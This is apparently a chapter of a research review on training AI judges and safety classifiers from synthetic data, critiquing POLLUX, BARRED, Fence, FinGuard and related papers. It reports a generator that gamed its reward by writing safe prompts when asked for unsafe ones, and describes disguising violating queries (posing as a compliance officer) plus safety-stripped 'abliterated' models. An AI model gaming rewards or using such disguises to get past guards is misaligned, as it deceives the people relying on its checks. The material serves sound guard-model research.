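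The correlation between the two judges is another reason to doubt that the 45 answers were typical. If two judges correlate with the same human scores at 0.897 and 0.882, they must correlate with each other at 0.58 or more. Prometheus and GPT-4 correlated at only about 0.47 on Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, which supplied some of the 45 answers. The sample must therefore have been easier to agree on than those benchmarks as a whole. Some of it came from the team's own test set, which has answers written for every score from 1 to 5, and that spread makes high correlations easier to reach.

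When GPT-4 had written the answers to fit a target score, the 13B student's grades had a correlation of 0.86 with the targets on both familiar and new rubrics. On answers that real models had written to requests from other benchmarks, its correlation with GPT-4's grades was about 0.47. Kim and colleagues suggest that the requests caused the drop, since their own are long and detailed and the benchmarks' are short. The use of artificial answers written to fit a score seems at least as likely a cause.

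As with the human examples in the previous section, data from the target source helped most. A 13B model trained on 12 general rubrics from FLASK scored 0.517 on FLASK's held-out questions, higher than Prometheus, which was trained on 1,000 rubrics. Prometheus did better on the other two benchmarks.

### Filtering critiques that contradict their verdict

*Atla Selene Mini*, which describes the 8B evaluator mentioned earlier, kept the verdicts in 16 existing datasets and used a model to write only the critiques. For every example, the model wrote one critique supporting the recorded verdict and one supporting a wrong verdict. On a five-point scale, the wrong score was at least two points from the recorded one. The paper then trained the evaluator on these pairs to make the correct evaluation more likely and the wrong one less likely.

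The model's critique didn't support the assigned verdict in 0.8% of critiques written for the recorded verdict and 23.7% of those written for the wrong one. The same difficulty probably affects target scores, because they also require the teacher to produce something other than its natural response.

An automatic check removed critiques that contradicted their verdicts from the recorded-verdict data. The finished model's critique contradicted its verdict in about 0.1% of roughly 3,000 test evaluations. However, the check only compares the critique with the verdict, so it does not catch a wrong verdict supported by a persuasive critique.

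The team also used a reward model, which is trained to score answers by quality, to select the better examples from four large datasets. They compared the selected subsets with random subsets of the same size, for instance 20,000 examples each. Selection improved the trained judge a good deal on some datasets and much less on others, so the team chose a threshold for each dataset by experiment. The final model averaged 0.756 across three types of grading task, compared with 0.743 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.779 for GPT-4o. These averages don't show how much selection contributed.

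### POLLUX: expert criteria and synthetic training data

*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLLUX, a Russian-language benchmark. Panels of editors, translators, scientists, programmers and other specialists wrote its 2,100 requests, which cover 35 types of task from summarising to verse, and all 66 criteria for grading the answers. Most criteria use a scale of 0 (inadequate), 1 (acceptable) and 2 (excellent). Two critical criteria are marked yes or no, for answers that are unreadable or that a censorship filter has blocked.

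The criteria for each answer depend on the task type and text style, and an average answer has about 16. Experts scored 11,500 answers from seven large models, with two to five people per criterion. They spent 24,447 hours and produced 467,751 usable scores, at a cost of about $262,000.

All of this expert work went into the test. A human-labelled training set of the same size would have doubled the budget and needed new experts, because reusing the same ones could have leaked information about the test. Martynov and colleagues therefore generated the training data synthetically. Three large models wrote 78,000 requests directly in Russian, and removing duplicates and foreign text left 26,000. Fifteen open models answered them, and DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored each answer on the relevant criteria and explained its scores.

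Here the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored existing answers, so their faults are ones that real models make. The quality of the labels depends entirely on how well DeepSeek-R1 grades, and it tended to choose the middle score. On the subjective criteria, such as naturalness and usefulness, its training labels averaged 0.96, while the experts' scores on the test answers averaged 1.48. The training answers were different from the test answers and may have been worse, so this gap may not all be error.

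The synthetic requests also differed from the experts' requests in length. The experts' requests for summaries averaged 3,297 characters because they included a long text, while the synthetic ones averaged 955. For journalistic writing, the synthetic requests were longer, averaging 842 characters compared with 136 for the experts' requests.

### Familiar and held-out tasks

The team trained judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both read a request, an answer, one criterion and its scoring rules, then write a score and the reason for it, without needing a reference answer. Eight of the 35 task types never appeared in training, including role play, recommendations, literary writing and code modification. Six criteria, such as rhyme quality and adherence to a character description, were also absent from training.

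The table compares the judges with the experts. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of a judge's scores matches the order of the experts' scores. Mean error is the average distance from the experts' most common score on the 0-to-2 scale. The last column is the unweighted average of the published errors for the 27 familiar task types.

| Judge | Rank correlation, held-out tasks | Mean error, held-out tasks | Mean error, familiar tasks |
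|---|---|---|---|
| POLLUX 7B | 0.619 | 0.489 | 0.44 |
| POLLUX 32B | 0.627 | 0.483 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.647 | 0.356 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.674 | 0.335 | 0.25 |

The 32B judge's rank correlation is 0.020 below its teacher's and 0.047 below GPT-4o's on held-out tasks. (The paper's discussion swaps the two gaps.) Martynov and colleagues conclude that the 32B judge can substitute for the larger models on their benchmark. However, its mean error is 44% larger than GPT-4o's on held-out tasks and about two-thirds larger on familiar ones.

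The two measures disagree partly because rank correlation doesn't depend on the general level of the scores. On held-out tasks the experts averaged 1.40, the 32B judge 1.18, DeepSeek-R1 1.84 and GPT-4o 1.68. The experts' most common score was 2 on most criteria, so a judge that gives high scores often matches them exactly. The small judges seem to have learned the middling scores of their training data, much as a student trained on too many true claims leans towards "true".

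Both small judges made larger errors on held-out tasks, but so did DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which had no POLLUX training, so the held-out tasks were probably harder to grade. The small judges' disadvantage against these two models was no greater on held-out tasks than on familiar ones, which is decent evidence that what they learned carries over to new kinds of request.

The evidence on new criteria is weaker. Experts also graded the held-out tasks on many familiar criteria, so the totals mix new and familiar ones. On adherence to a character description, one of the new criteria, the 32B judge had a mean error of 0.55, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o and 1.18 for DeepSeek-R1. The experts graded this criterion strictly, with an average score of 0.80, so a judge that tends to give the middle score would do well even if it were poor at assessing character.

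When two experts scored an answer and disagreed, there was no most common score, so the error calculation excluded the case. These 15,300 cases made up 9.6% of all scored items and were presumably among the hardest, so excluding them probably makes every judge look somewhat better than it is.

The team also tested M-Prometheus 14B, a multilingual successor to Prometheus. Its average score was 3.46 on a scale with a maximum of 2, so it evidently kept grading out of five. Its rank correlation with the experts was 0.02. A judge that accepts any rubric in principle may still depend on the format it was trained on.

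Even the larger judges misjudged which models were best. On the held-out tasks, the experts ranked T-pro, the model from which the team trained the 32B judge, sixth of seven, while the 32B judge ranked it second. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both ranked it first, so the 32B judge's high ranking may not be favouritism towards the model it was trained from. T-pro's answers apparently have some quality that language models score more highly than Russian experts do.

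### From quality scores to safety verdicts

Averaging scores across criteria works for grading quality because a dull but accurate answer is still worth something, but in safety grading one violation can decide the verdict. Suppose an answer is graded on 16 criteria, the average number in POLLUX, and scores 2 on fifteen of them and 0 on safety. Its mean is 1.88, far above the 1.57 that experts gave the best model on the held-out tasks. A judge could miss every such violation and its scores could still correlate very closely with the experts' scores across all criteria.

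Scoring each criterion separately, as POLLUX does, lets a program apply the right rule, which is to call an answer unsafe if any one score is too low. But each added criterion is another chance for a false alarm. The judge in the earlier example, which was right 98% of the time on each criterion, would pass only 72% of safe answers with 16 criteria instead of five. A safety rubric should therefore have few criteria, or the judge should be very accurate on each one.

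Scores also need a cutoff to become verdicts. If 3 and above counts as safe, scoring an answer 3 when it deserves a 2 lets an unsafe answer through, but mistaking a 5 for a 4 doesn't change the verdict. These two errors have similar effects on correlation. A developer using a scoring judge for safety therefore needs to know its recall and precision at the chosen cutoff, which neither project reports.

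Generating answers to match a target score is riskier when there are only two labels. An answer that misses its target by one point on a five-point scale is only slightly mislabelled, but one that misses a safe-or-unsafe target gets the opposite of its correct label. Suppose a developer prompts a teacher model for an answer that helps a bank customer avoid a reporting duty, and the teacher refuses. If the program stores the refusal as "unsafe", the student model learns to treat refusing as a violation. Regrading each answer without showing the grader its target would catch many of these errors.

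The POLLUX critical criteria cover serious failures such as unreadable answers and answers blocked by a censorship filter. They look like the closest match to a safety rule, but they don't test whether an answer is safe, and under many safety rules a refusal is the correct response. Violations were extremely rare in the test data, partly because the team removed items where an expert had reported one. The 32B judge's mean error was 0.016 on unreadable answers and 0.043 on blocked ones. A program that always answered "no violation" would have had errors of about 0.00 and 0.02.

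POLLUX has a separate safety criterion, but only 30 of its 2,100 requests are meant to provoke harmful answers. The experts' scores on that criterion averaged 1.93 out of 2, which leaves few unsafe answers on which to test a judge.

Kim and colleagues tested harmlessness more directly by giving the judges pairs of answers, without a reference answer, and checking whether they preferred the one people had chosen as less harmful. Prometheus 13B agreed with people on 82.8% of pairs, compared with 87.9% for the same model before training and 93.1% for GPT-4. The 7B model's agreement rose from 81.0% before training to 84.5% after. These percentages fit a set of 58 pairs, so after training the 13B model agreed with people on three fewer pairs and the 7B model on two more, and either change could be chance. Training on 100,000 graded answers about general quality had no clear effect on the models'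 ability to recognise harm.

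## Training data from a written policy alone: BARRED

BARRED, which Mazza and Levi released in April 2026, generates training data from a written rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled samples, without human labelling. A teacher model writes each example to fit one of two labels, so an example that misses its target is mislabelled. Most of the work goes into varying the examples and checking that each one fits its label.

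### From a rule to a training example

GPT-5-mini does all the writing and checking:

1. It reads the rule and some of the samples, and lists dimensions, meaning the ways in which cases under this rule can differ. One dimension for a rule about repeated messages might be the number of repetitions.
2. For each dimension, it lists possible values and estimates how likely each one is. Asking for a whole distribution tends to give more variety than asking for one value at a time.
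3. The program picks a dimension, one of its values and a label at random.
4. GPT-5-mini writes a borderline example to match, with a reason for the label.
5. Three more copies of GPT-5-mini check the example. An advocate always defends the chosen label, and two judges give verdicts. The published first-round prompt shows the judges only the example and the rule. If both choose the intended label, the example joins the training set. Otherwise they read the other arguments, including the advocate's, and vote once more.
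6. If the judges still don't agree on the intended label, GPT-5-mini revises the example to meet their objections and the check starts again. After a set number of failures, the program discards the example.

The program picks each value with equal probability, regardless of the likelihood GPT-5-mini estimated for it. Rare situations therefore appear as often as common ones, which improves coverage but makes the training set less like real traffic. Mazza and Levi found that accuracy rose as they used more values, quickly at first and then more slowly.

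One of the rules requires a customer-service assistant to give a set redirect message once a user has sent the same message three times, even if reworded. In the published example, the program drew the label for "not repeated too often" and the value that swapping a word for its opposite changes the meaning, so such messages don't count as repeats.

GPT-5-mini wrote a chat about a parlay, a bet that combines several smaller bets called legs. The user asks whether adding legs raises the payout, whether adding legs lowers it, and whether removing legs lowers it. In the first round, one judge accepted the label, while the other treated the questions as three versions of the same one. In the second round, the judges switched sides, so they still disagreed. GPT-5-mini then deleted the second question and ended the chat with a new one about cashing out early.

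The label is now reliable, but the example is easy because at most two of the questions resemble each other. A draft meant to contain no health advice also became easier when it was revised. It originally described the symptoms of three kinds of conjunctivitis, and one judge objected that this could influence a health decision. The revision kept the definitions but dropped nearly all the symptoms. So the check makes labels more reliable partly by removing the borderline cases that the method is meant to produce.

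The parlay example is also inconsistent about the rule's limit, a problem that debate can't fix. Mazza and Levi describe the label as covering three repetitions or fewer, but the rule applies at three. By their description, the first draft was correctly labelled even if all three questions were the same. This may just be a slip, but a rule with an unclear limit will produce inconsistent labels however many judges check them.

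Other drafts were plainly wrong, and the check caught them. One was supposed to comply with a rule against revealing employees' locations but gave the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected it in both rounds. Another, a research plan labelled valid, relied on a tool that was not on the permitted list. One judge noticed this, and the other then agreed.

One judge is told to count borderline cases as meeting the criterion and the other is told not to, so an accepted label has to hold under both readings. However, both judges are copies of the teacher and may share its mistakes. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) points out the same limit in a simpler method. The teacher wrote messages to fit chosen answers, and in a second pass, a model that didn't know the intended answer had to arrive at it. A model from another family later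 disagreed with 3.5% of the labels in the test data. This rate is low, but the tasks were mostly routine, such as sending support tickets to the right department, and the teacher wasn't trying to write borderline cases.

### Four tasks

Mazza and Levi tested their student models on human-labelled items and on synthetic items. The synthetic tests came from a similar pipeline with new seeds and dimensions, and a human annotator verified every item.

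| Task | Source of the human test items | Human items | Synthetic items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 34 from a public benchmark, 124 added by the team | 158 | 114 |
| Employee locations | 22 from the same benchmark, 90 added by the team | 112 | 117 |
| Research plans | 82 valid plans, and 82 with faults that an annotator introduced | 164 | 124 |
| Health advice | Sample from a public dataset | 200 | 123 |

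The students were two open Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model. Each trained on 1,000 synthetic examples per task. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on the human test and then on the synthetic one.

| Judge | Repeated messages | Employee locations | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 96 / 93 | 87 / 98 | 93 / 98 | 89 / 99 |
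| Qwen 14B, trained | 93 / 91 | 85 / 97 | 92 / 98 | 85 / 98 |
| Qwen 3B, trained | 92 / 88 | 80 / 95 | 87 / 91 | 79 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94 / 90 | 87 / 98 | 92 / 93 | 73 / 94 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 90 / 90 | 82 / 97 | 80 / 58 | 85 / 97 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, prompted | 89 / 86 | 77 / 93 | 87 / 88 | 75 / 81 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52 / 60 | 70 / 85 | 52 / 53 | 80 / 91 |
| Qwen 14B, prompted | 48 / 54 | 53 / 59 | 50 / 40 | 60 / 72 |

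Training clearly worked. The 14B model went from roughly chance on three of the human tests to between 85% and 93% on all four.

### Do the students beat the frontier judges?

The 14B student does not beat both GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 on any of the human tests, although Mazza and Levi claim that their students consistently outperform the prompted judges. It trails GPT-5-mini by 1 point on repeated messages and 2 on employee locations, ties with it on research plans, and leads it by 12 on health advice, where it ties with GPT-4.1.

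With 112 to 200 items per test, most of these gaps are too small to interpret. The 2-point deficit on employee locations has a 95% margin of about ±9 points, if the two scores are treated as independent. Only two of the 14B student's leads over these judges are clearly larger than chance would explain: 12 points over GPT-5-mini on health advice (±8) and 12 points over GPT-4.1 on research plans (±7). Overall, the 14B student was about as accurate as the better of the two judges on every task, while each judge did badly on one. That is still useful for a company that has to screen every message.

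The paper's conclusion makes a similar claim for the 3B student, but the evidence is weaker. The 3B student trails GPT-5-mini on three of the four human tests. It's also only 0 to 4 points ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard model from OpenAI that takes any policy in its prompt and had no training on these tasks. A developer with a new rule could try that model before generating any data.

The trained GPT-4.1-nano has the best record. It matches or beats every prompted judge on all four human tests, though it never leads the best prompted judge by more than 4 points. But it is a commercial model that companies can't run on their own machines.

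The term "frontier" also overstates the baselines. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini both date from 2025, and the comparison includes neither the full GPT-5 nor any other company's leading model. Mazza and Levi work at Plurai, which sells tools of this kind, and their team added most of the human test items for two of the tasks. An independent test would be more useful than more results from the same team.

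### A teacher that scores below its students

On health advice, GPT-5-mini scored 73% as a judge, but two student models trained on data it wrote and checked scored 85% and 89%. This is probably because writing a clear case of health advice is easier than deciding whether someone else's sentence counts as advice. The 20 seed samples also came from the dataset used for testing, so GPT-5-mini had examples of that dataset's text.

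GPT-5-mini scored 94% on the synthetic health test, 21 points higher than on the human one. The trained students also scored 10 to 16 points higher on the synthetic test. Judges trained to detect suicidal crises show a similar drop from synthetic to handwritten conversations, as a later section describes. Scores are higher on synthetic tests partly because examples from one pipeline have a lot in common. When Khan and Misri tested on text from the same generator as their training data, a simple classifier based on word and character sequences scored 85.9%. Their fine-tuned encoder, with about 395 million parameters, scored 86.9%, a difference within the margin of error. High accuracy on such a test may therefore require little understanding of the text.

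Synthetic tests can also greatly exaggerate one judge's advantage over another. GPT-4.1 scored 80% on the human research plans but only 58% on the synthetic ones. GPT-5-mini, which wrote the synthetic plans, scored 92% on the human plans and 93% on the synthetic ones.

### How much the debate contributes

Mazza and Levi also trained students without the debate check. Accuracy on the human test fell from 85% to 58%, and to 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples instead. On the synthetic test, both alternatives scored 65%, compared with 99% for the full method.

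The paper doesn't say which task or student these figures cover. No trained model in the main results scored exactly 85% and 99%. The closest is the 14B student on health advice, with 85% and 98%. That model scored 60% before any training, so if the figures are for it, training on 1,000 unchecked examples didn't improve its score.

Random labelling errors would probably not cause a 27-point fall. Khan and Misri replaced some of their training labels with wrong ones and measured accuracy on clean test items. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when 20% of the labels were replaced at random, and by 8.7 points when 40% were. When 20% were replaced with the option most easily confused with the right one, it fell by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. In a task with two labels, there is only one possible wrong label, so the 7.4-point drop is probably a better guide than the 3.4-point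 one, but it is still far below 27. Either a very large share of the first drafts had the wrong label, or the errors followed a pattern that the student learned.

Checking the labels evidently matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show that debate is the best way to check them. The obvious alternative is to keep an example when two judges independently give it the intended label, without debate. BARRED already accepts those examples after the first round, so the second round can only add examples that at least one judge initially rejected.

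The team's records suggest that debate added few examples. They analysed 1,350 debates about research plans, and just under 70% reached the intended label immediately. If these debates produced the full set of 1,000 examples, at most about 945 passed in the first round, so somewhat more than 55 entered after discussion. The judges' objections also guided the revisions, but two judges voting separately could write down reasons that serve the same purpose.

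Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made the missing comparison on other tasks. They gave seven benchmarks to five copies of a model and compared a simple majority vote with several forms of debate:

| Model | One copy | Best form of debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

These are averages over the seven benchmarks. On the benchmark closest to safety judging (predicting which of two answers people preferred), every method scored between 44% and 54%, so this benchmark provides little evidence about either approach.

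Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If five copies each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. Now suppose the copies discuss the question first, and each adds the answers it sees to its existing belief as extra votes. On average, 60% of those answers are right, so the average belief in the right answer stays at 60%. This process is called a martingale, which means it can move either way at each step but its expected value doesn't change.

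This result depends on symmetry. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result with a proof that debate can beat voting under different assumptions, and *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate had a persistent advantage over voting in one small Qwen model. BARRED isn't symmetric either, because its judges have different instructions and its advocate never changes position.

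In the same model, suppose a judge is undecided, with the equivalent of two votes for each label. It then adds its own last answer and the other judge's, each equally likely to go either way, plus the advocate's fixed vote for the intended label. On average, the intended label now has four of the seven votes, or 57%. The advocate's vote therefore pushes judges towards the intended label whether it is right or wrong, which helps on drafts that already had the right label and does harm on the rest.

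In another published debate, the draft explained how vaccine adjuvants work and had the label "no health advice". One judge disagreed, then changed its verdict, noting that both other participants, one of them the advocate, had argued against it. The final label looks right here, but *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found that majority pressure makes models less likely to correct an error independently. Whenever the judges split in BARRED, the dissenting judge is outnumbered two to one.

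### What one-sided label errors do to a student

If a teacher misses violations more often than it raises false alarms, the student becomes too permissive, and the size of the effect follows from the two error rates. Let a be the share of unsafe items that the teacher labels safe, and b the share of safe items that it labels unsafe. Suppose a text has a true probability p of being unsafe. The probability that the teacher labels it unsafe is

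q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

With enough data, the student learns to predict q, because it only ever sees the teacher's labels. It flags the text when q is above 0.5. Solving for p gives the threshold that the student actually applies:

p > (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) derive this result in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. They assume that a and b add up to less than 1 and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the item is really safe or unsafe.

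If the teacher makes both errors at the same rate, the threshold stays at 0.5 (with a = b = 20%, it is 0.3 / 0.6). If the teacher misses 20% of unsafe items and never raises a false alarm, the threshold rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The student then passes some texts that are more likely than not to be unsafe, and more examples from the same teacher won't help.

The audit of GPT-4o-mini by Kumar and colleagues gives realistic values. GPT-4o-mini missed 13 of the 112 answers that people judged unsafe and wrongly flagged one of the 88 safe ones. So a is 11.6%, b is 1.1%, and a student trained on such labels would have a threshold of

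(0.5 − 0.011) / (1 − 0.116 − 0.011) ≈ 0.56

Random variation in the 13 misses alone gives a range of roughly 0.53 to 0.59.

The composition of the sample matters more. GPT-4o-mini had called half of the answers in it unsafe, and in a set with more safe verdicts, the misses make up a larger share of all unsafe answers. If GPT-4o-mini called only a quarter of the answers unsafe, and 13% of its safe verdicts were still wrong, it would miss 28% of the unsafe answers and the threshold would be about 0.70. If it called only a tenth unsafe, it would miss more than half of the unsafe answers, and the formula would give a threshold above 1, so a student trained on those labels would never flag anything.

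That last case is too pessimistic, because teachers usually catch blatant violations and miss borderline ones. A student would still learn to flag the worst texts, but most of its errors would be on borderline violations, where an operator is also least likely to notice them in testing.

Khan and Misri's experiments fit part of this account. If a teacher misses 11.6% of unsafe items, q can't exceed 0.884 even for a text that is certainly unsafe, so noisy labels should make a student less confident. In every run with corrupted labels, their model's average confidence was below its accuracy.

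The shift is easy to correct when the error rates are known. Since q always rises with p, these label errors don't change the ranking of texts and only misplace the cutoff. Natarajan and colleagues show that the right cutoff for q is (1 − a + b)/2, which is about 0.45 with the audit's figures. Weighting examples labelled unsafe about 1.23 times as heavily as those labelled safe during training has the same effect. On an artificial dataset, their methods achieved over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

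*Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) notes that developers often don't know the error rates in practice, and that without them the best possible classifier can't be learned from the noisy labels alone. An audit like the one by Kumar and colleagues can estimate these rates with little effort. Mazza and Levi already had most of the information for an estimate, because a person verified every item in the synthetic tests and a similar pipeline generated the training data. The number of labels that person corrected in each direction would have given rough values for a and b, but the paper doesn't report it.

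### Fence: making synthetic violations look real

BARRED mainly checks labels, while *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, July 2026) tries to make synthetic text resemble the queries that a deployed system receives. Lakara, Shi and Silavong built it at JPMorgan Chase for two internal tools. One, a search engine for financial reports, needed protection from prompt injection (text intended to make a model ignore its instructions). The other, a chatbot that answers questions about cash management, should reject off-topic queries.

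A generator model writes unsafe queries, using harmless queries from the real system and a description of the violation. A second model, the discriminator, compares one real query with one synthetic query, picks out the synthetic one, and explains its choice. A third model, the optimizer, uses that explanation to rewrite the generator's prompt so that the next batch has fewer signs of being synthetic. The cycle ends after a set number of rounds or when the optimizer predicts little further improvement. Lakara and colleagues don't report the discriminator's final accuracy, so it's unclear how realistic the queries became.

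All the real queries were harmless and all the synthetic ones were unsafe, so the discriminator could always pick out the synthetic query by its harmfulness, without judging realism. When the team let the optimizer also improve the discriminator's prompt, the prompt soon became an instruction to identify the harmful query. The team therefore kept that prompt fixed.

The student, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 queries for prompt injection and 500 for off-topic queries. Half of each set was real harmless queries and half was synthetic unsafe ones. The tests contained only real queries with human labels: 467 safe and 114 unsafe for prompt injection, and 154 safe and 46 unsafe for off-topic queries. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. The last row shows the score of a program that always answers "safe".

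| Judge | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B, full Fence data | 0.92 | 95% | 0.66 | 76% |
| Gemma 1B, data from a single pass | 0.86 | 92% | 0.45 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73 | 78% | 0.45 | 72% |
| Gemma 1B, untrained | 0.45 | 80% | 0.44 | 77% |
| Always "safe" | 0.45 | 80% | 0.44 | 77% |

The student did well on prompt injection but only modestly on off-topic queries. Its scores imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 safe ones. The untrained model did far worse and seems to have answered "safe" to everything.

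GPT-5.2's scores imply that it caught only about 2 of the 46 off-topic queries, and that on the other test it caught most of the injections but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe queries. GPT-5.2 was one of the strongest models of its time, so it could probably recognise an off-topic question. The more likely cause is its prompt, which another model wrote and which may not have made clear what the bank considered off-topic. The student had trained on hundreds of real harmless queries, so a fairer test would have included some of them in GPT-5.2's prompt.

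The comparison with single-pass data is more informative because the two methods differ only in whether the generator's prompt is revised. On off-topic queries, the single-pass student did about as badly as GPT-5.2. On injections, the full method was 3 points more accurate, which is barely more than chance would explain with one training run per method. Revision seems to have helped, most of all on off-topic queries, the harder task.

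One explanation is that the single-pass student learned to recognise synthetic text, which was also a risk in Apple's pipeline. Every unsafe training example came from a model and every safe one from a person, so the student could score perfectly in training by telling the two apart and still fail on an off-topic question from a real customer. Revising the generator removes some signs that the text is synthetic but doesn't guarantee that none remain.

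Kumar and colleagues measured the difference between sets of text more directly, by training a simple classifier on embeddings to tell their training prompts from those in three safety benchmarks. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.998, compared with 0.50 when it had to separate two halves of the training prompts. On Fence's data, this test would give a high score even if the synthetic queries were perfectly realistic, because harmful and harmless queries differ in content. To test realism, a developer would need synthetic harmless queries to compare with the real ones. Adding some synthetic harmless queries to the training set would also weaken the shortcut, since text written by a model would no longer always be unsafe. BARRED avoids this particular shortcut because GPT-5-mini writes the examples for both labels.

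## Training data from financial regulations: FinGuard

FinGuard, which Dou and colleagues at Alibaba and Soochow University presented in May 2026, starts from published regulations, whereas Fence needed real customer queries to imitate. As in BARRED, a model writes the examples for both labels. The same pipeline produced both the training data for an 8-billion-parameter guard model and the test set, FinGuard-Bench, so the results are harder to interpret.

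### From regulations to queries

Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, did most of the writing:

1. It read 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators and extracted compliance points, such as prohibited behaviours and examples of violations.
2. A clustering program grouped similar points by their embeddings, and each group became a draft category.
3. Three senior financial experts separated overlapping categories, such as illegal fundraising and unauthorised investment advice, and added some that the extraction had missed. They ended with 11 categories and 35 subcategories.
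4. The team wrote 10 keywords for each subcategory and expanded them to 4,722. For each keyword, Qwen wrote three queries in the voice of someone trying to break the rule, 13,980 in all.
5. It rewrote each query three times to hide its purpose, using one to three of eight strategies. The user might pose as a compliance officer, for example, or present the request as a way to make a workflow more efficient.
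6. For each of the resulting 55,920 violating queries, it wrote a compliant counterpart.

The team's example pairs "How to fabricate financial statements" with the counterpart "How to identify fabricated financial statements". A student that flags any mention of fabrication would get one of the two wrong, so the pair teaches the student to look at what the user wants.

Dou and colleagues say the safe counterparts keep the surface structure of the original queries, but their prompt only asks for the same business topic. It also asks for natural, concise wording, while the prompt for the harder violations asks for complexity. Unsafe queries are therefore probably longer and more convoluted than safe ones, and a student model could learn to flag convoluted questions, a shortcut that would also work on FinGuard-Bench.

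The labels can also be wrong. Someone who poses as a compliance officer to learn how fraud works may ask nearly the same question as someone who really wants to detect fraud. The pipeline labels the first query unsafe and the second safe.

### Labelling 1.4 million answers

The team gave the queries to eight ordinary models and four "abliterated" ones, whose safety training had been removed. Two of the twelve also answered in a reasoning mode. Each query received about 13 answers, ranging from refusals to full instructions. As in POLLUX, the models were not given a target label for their answers.

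Dou and colleagues checked the Qwen models' majority vote on the answers against only 50 human-labelled examples and found an F1 above 0.95. If half of those examples were unsafe, an F1 that high allows at most two errors. Two errors in 50 could mean a true error rate as high as about 14%, or about 200,000 wrong labels among the 1.45 million answers. The named voters all come from one model family, so they may share mistakes, like the judges in BARRED.

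The team also filtered the data for quality and removed under 1%, which they took as evidence that the pipeline works well. But the filter's prompt only covers unreadable text, such as repeated words, random characters and strings of links, so the filter doesn't check the labels.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team balanced safe and unsafe examples and trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA for one pass, or about 7,700 weight updates.

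### Self-play

In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes new queries and learns from classifying them:

1. A program picks a subcategory and an intended label at random.
2. The model, prompted as a generator, writes a query to match.
3. The same model, prompted as a guard, classifies the query eight times, with some random variation between attempts.
4. The program calculates s, the share of verdicts that match the intended label. It discards the query if s is 0 or 1.
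5. It updates the model's weights using a reward for each role.

The guard earns 1 for a verdict that matches the intended label, 0 for one that doesn't and −0.5 for output in the wrong format. The training method compares each reward with the average for the same query, so a correct verdict counts for more on a query that the guard usually gets wrong. The generator's reward is

r = exp(−(s − 0.5)² / 2σ²)

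with σ set to 0.25. It is highest when the guard is right half the time:

| Matching verdicts out of 8 | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's reward | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Apple's generator received a higher reward the more wrong the classifier was, and it learned to write safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones. FinGuard's reward discourages this. If the generator writes a harmless query under the label "unsafe" and the guard recognises it as harmless, s is close to 0 and the reward is small or zero.

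Unlike FinGuard, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which trains a chat model against its own attacks, gives the attacker the highest reward when the defence fails completely. A separate judge model scores each answer, so the attacker can't earn a reward by mislabelling its request. FinGuard has no such judge in this stage. If a query has the wrong label but a few of the guard's eight verdicts match it, the guard learns from the wrong label. Ambiguous queries are also a problem, because they split the guard's verdicts evenly and earn the generator its maximum reward.

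The team used self-play only for queries, because they had no reliable way to label newly generated answers.

### The results and a program that flags everything

The table gives the F1 score, in per cent, for the unsafe class on the 1,020 query-answer pairs in FinGuard-Bench. The last row shows the score of a program that labels every pair unsafe.

| Judge | Queries | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
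| FinGuard without self-play | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 11.2 | 19.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 17.0 | 29.2 |
| Always "unsafe" | 84.4 | 47.2 |

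The experts labeled 744 of the 1,020 queries unsafe. The program in the last row has a recall of 100% and a precision of 72.9%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.729 / 1.729 = 0.844. That is higher than the score of any general model or guard model, and slightly higher than FinGuard's before self-play.

When most items are unsafe, F1 does little to penalise false alarms. FinGuard would score 90.2 if it caught 82% of the unsafe queries with no false alarms, or if it caught all of them but wrongly flagged 58% of the safe ones. A bank could use the first version, but the second would block most ordinary customers. Dou and colleagues report neither precision nor recall, so readers can't tell which version FinGuard more closely resembles.

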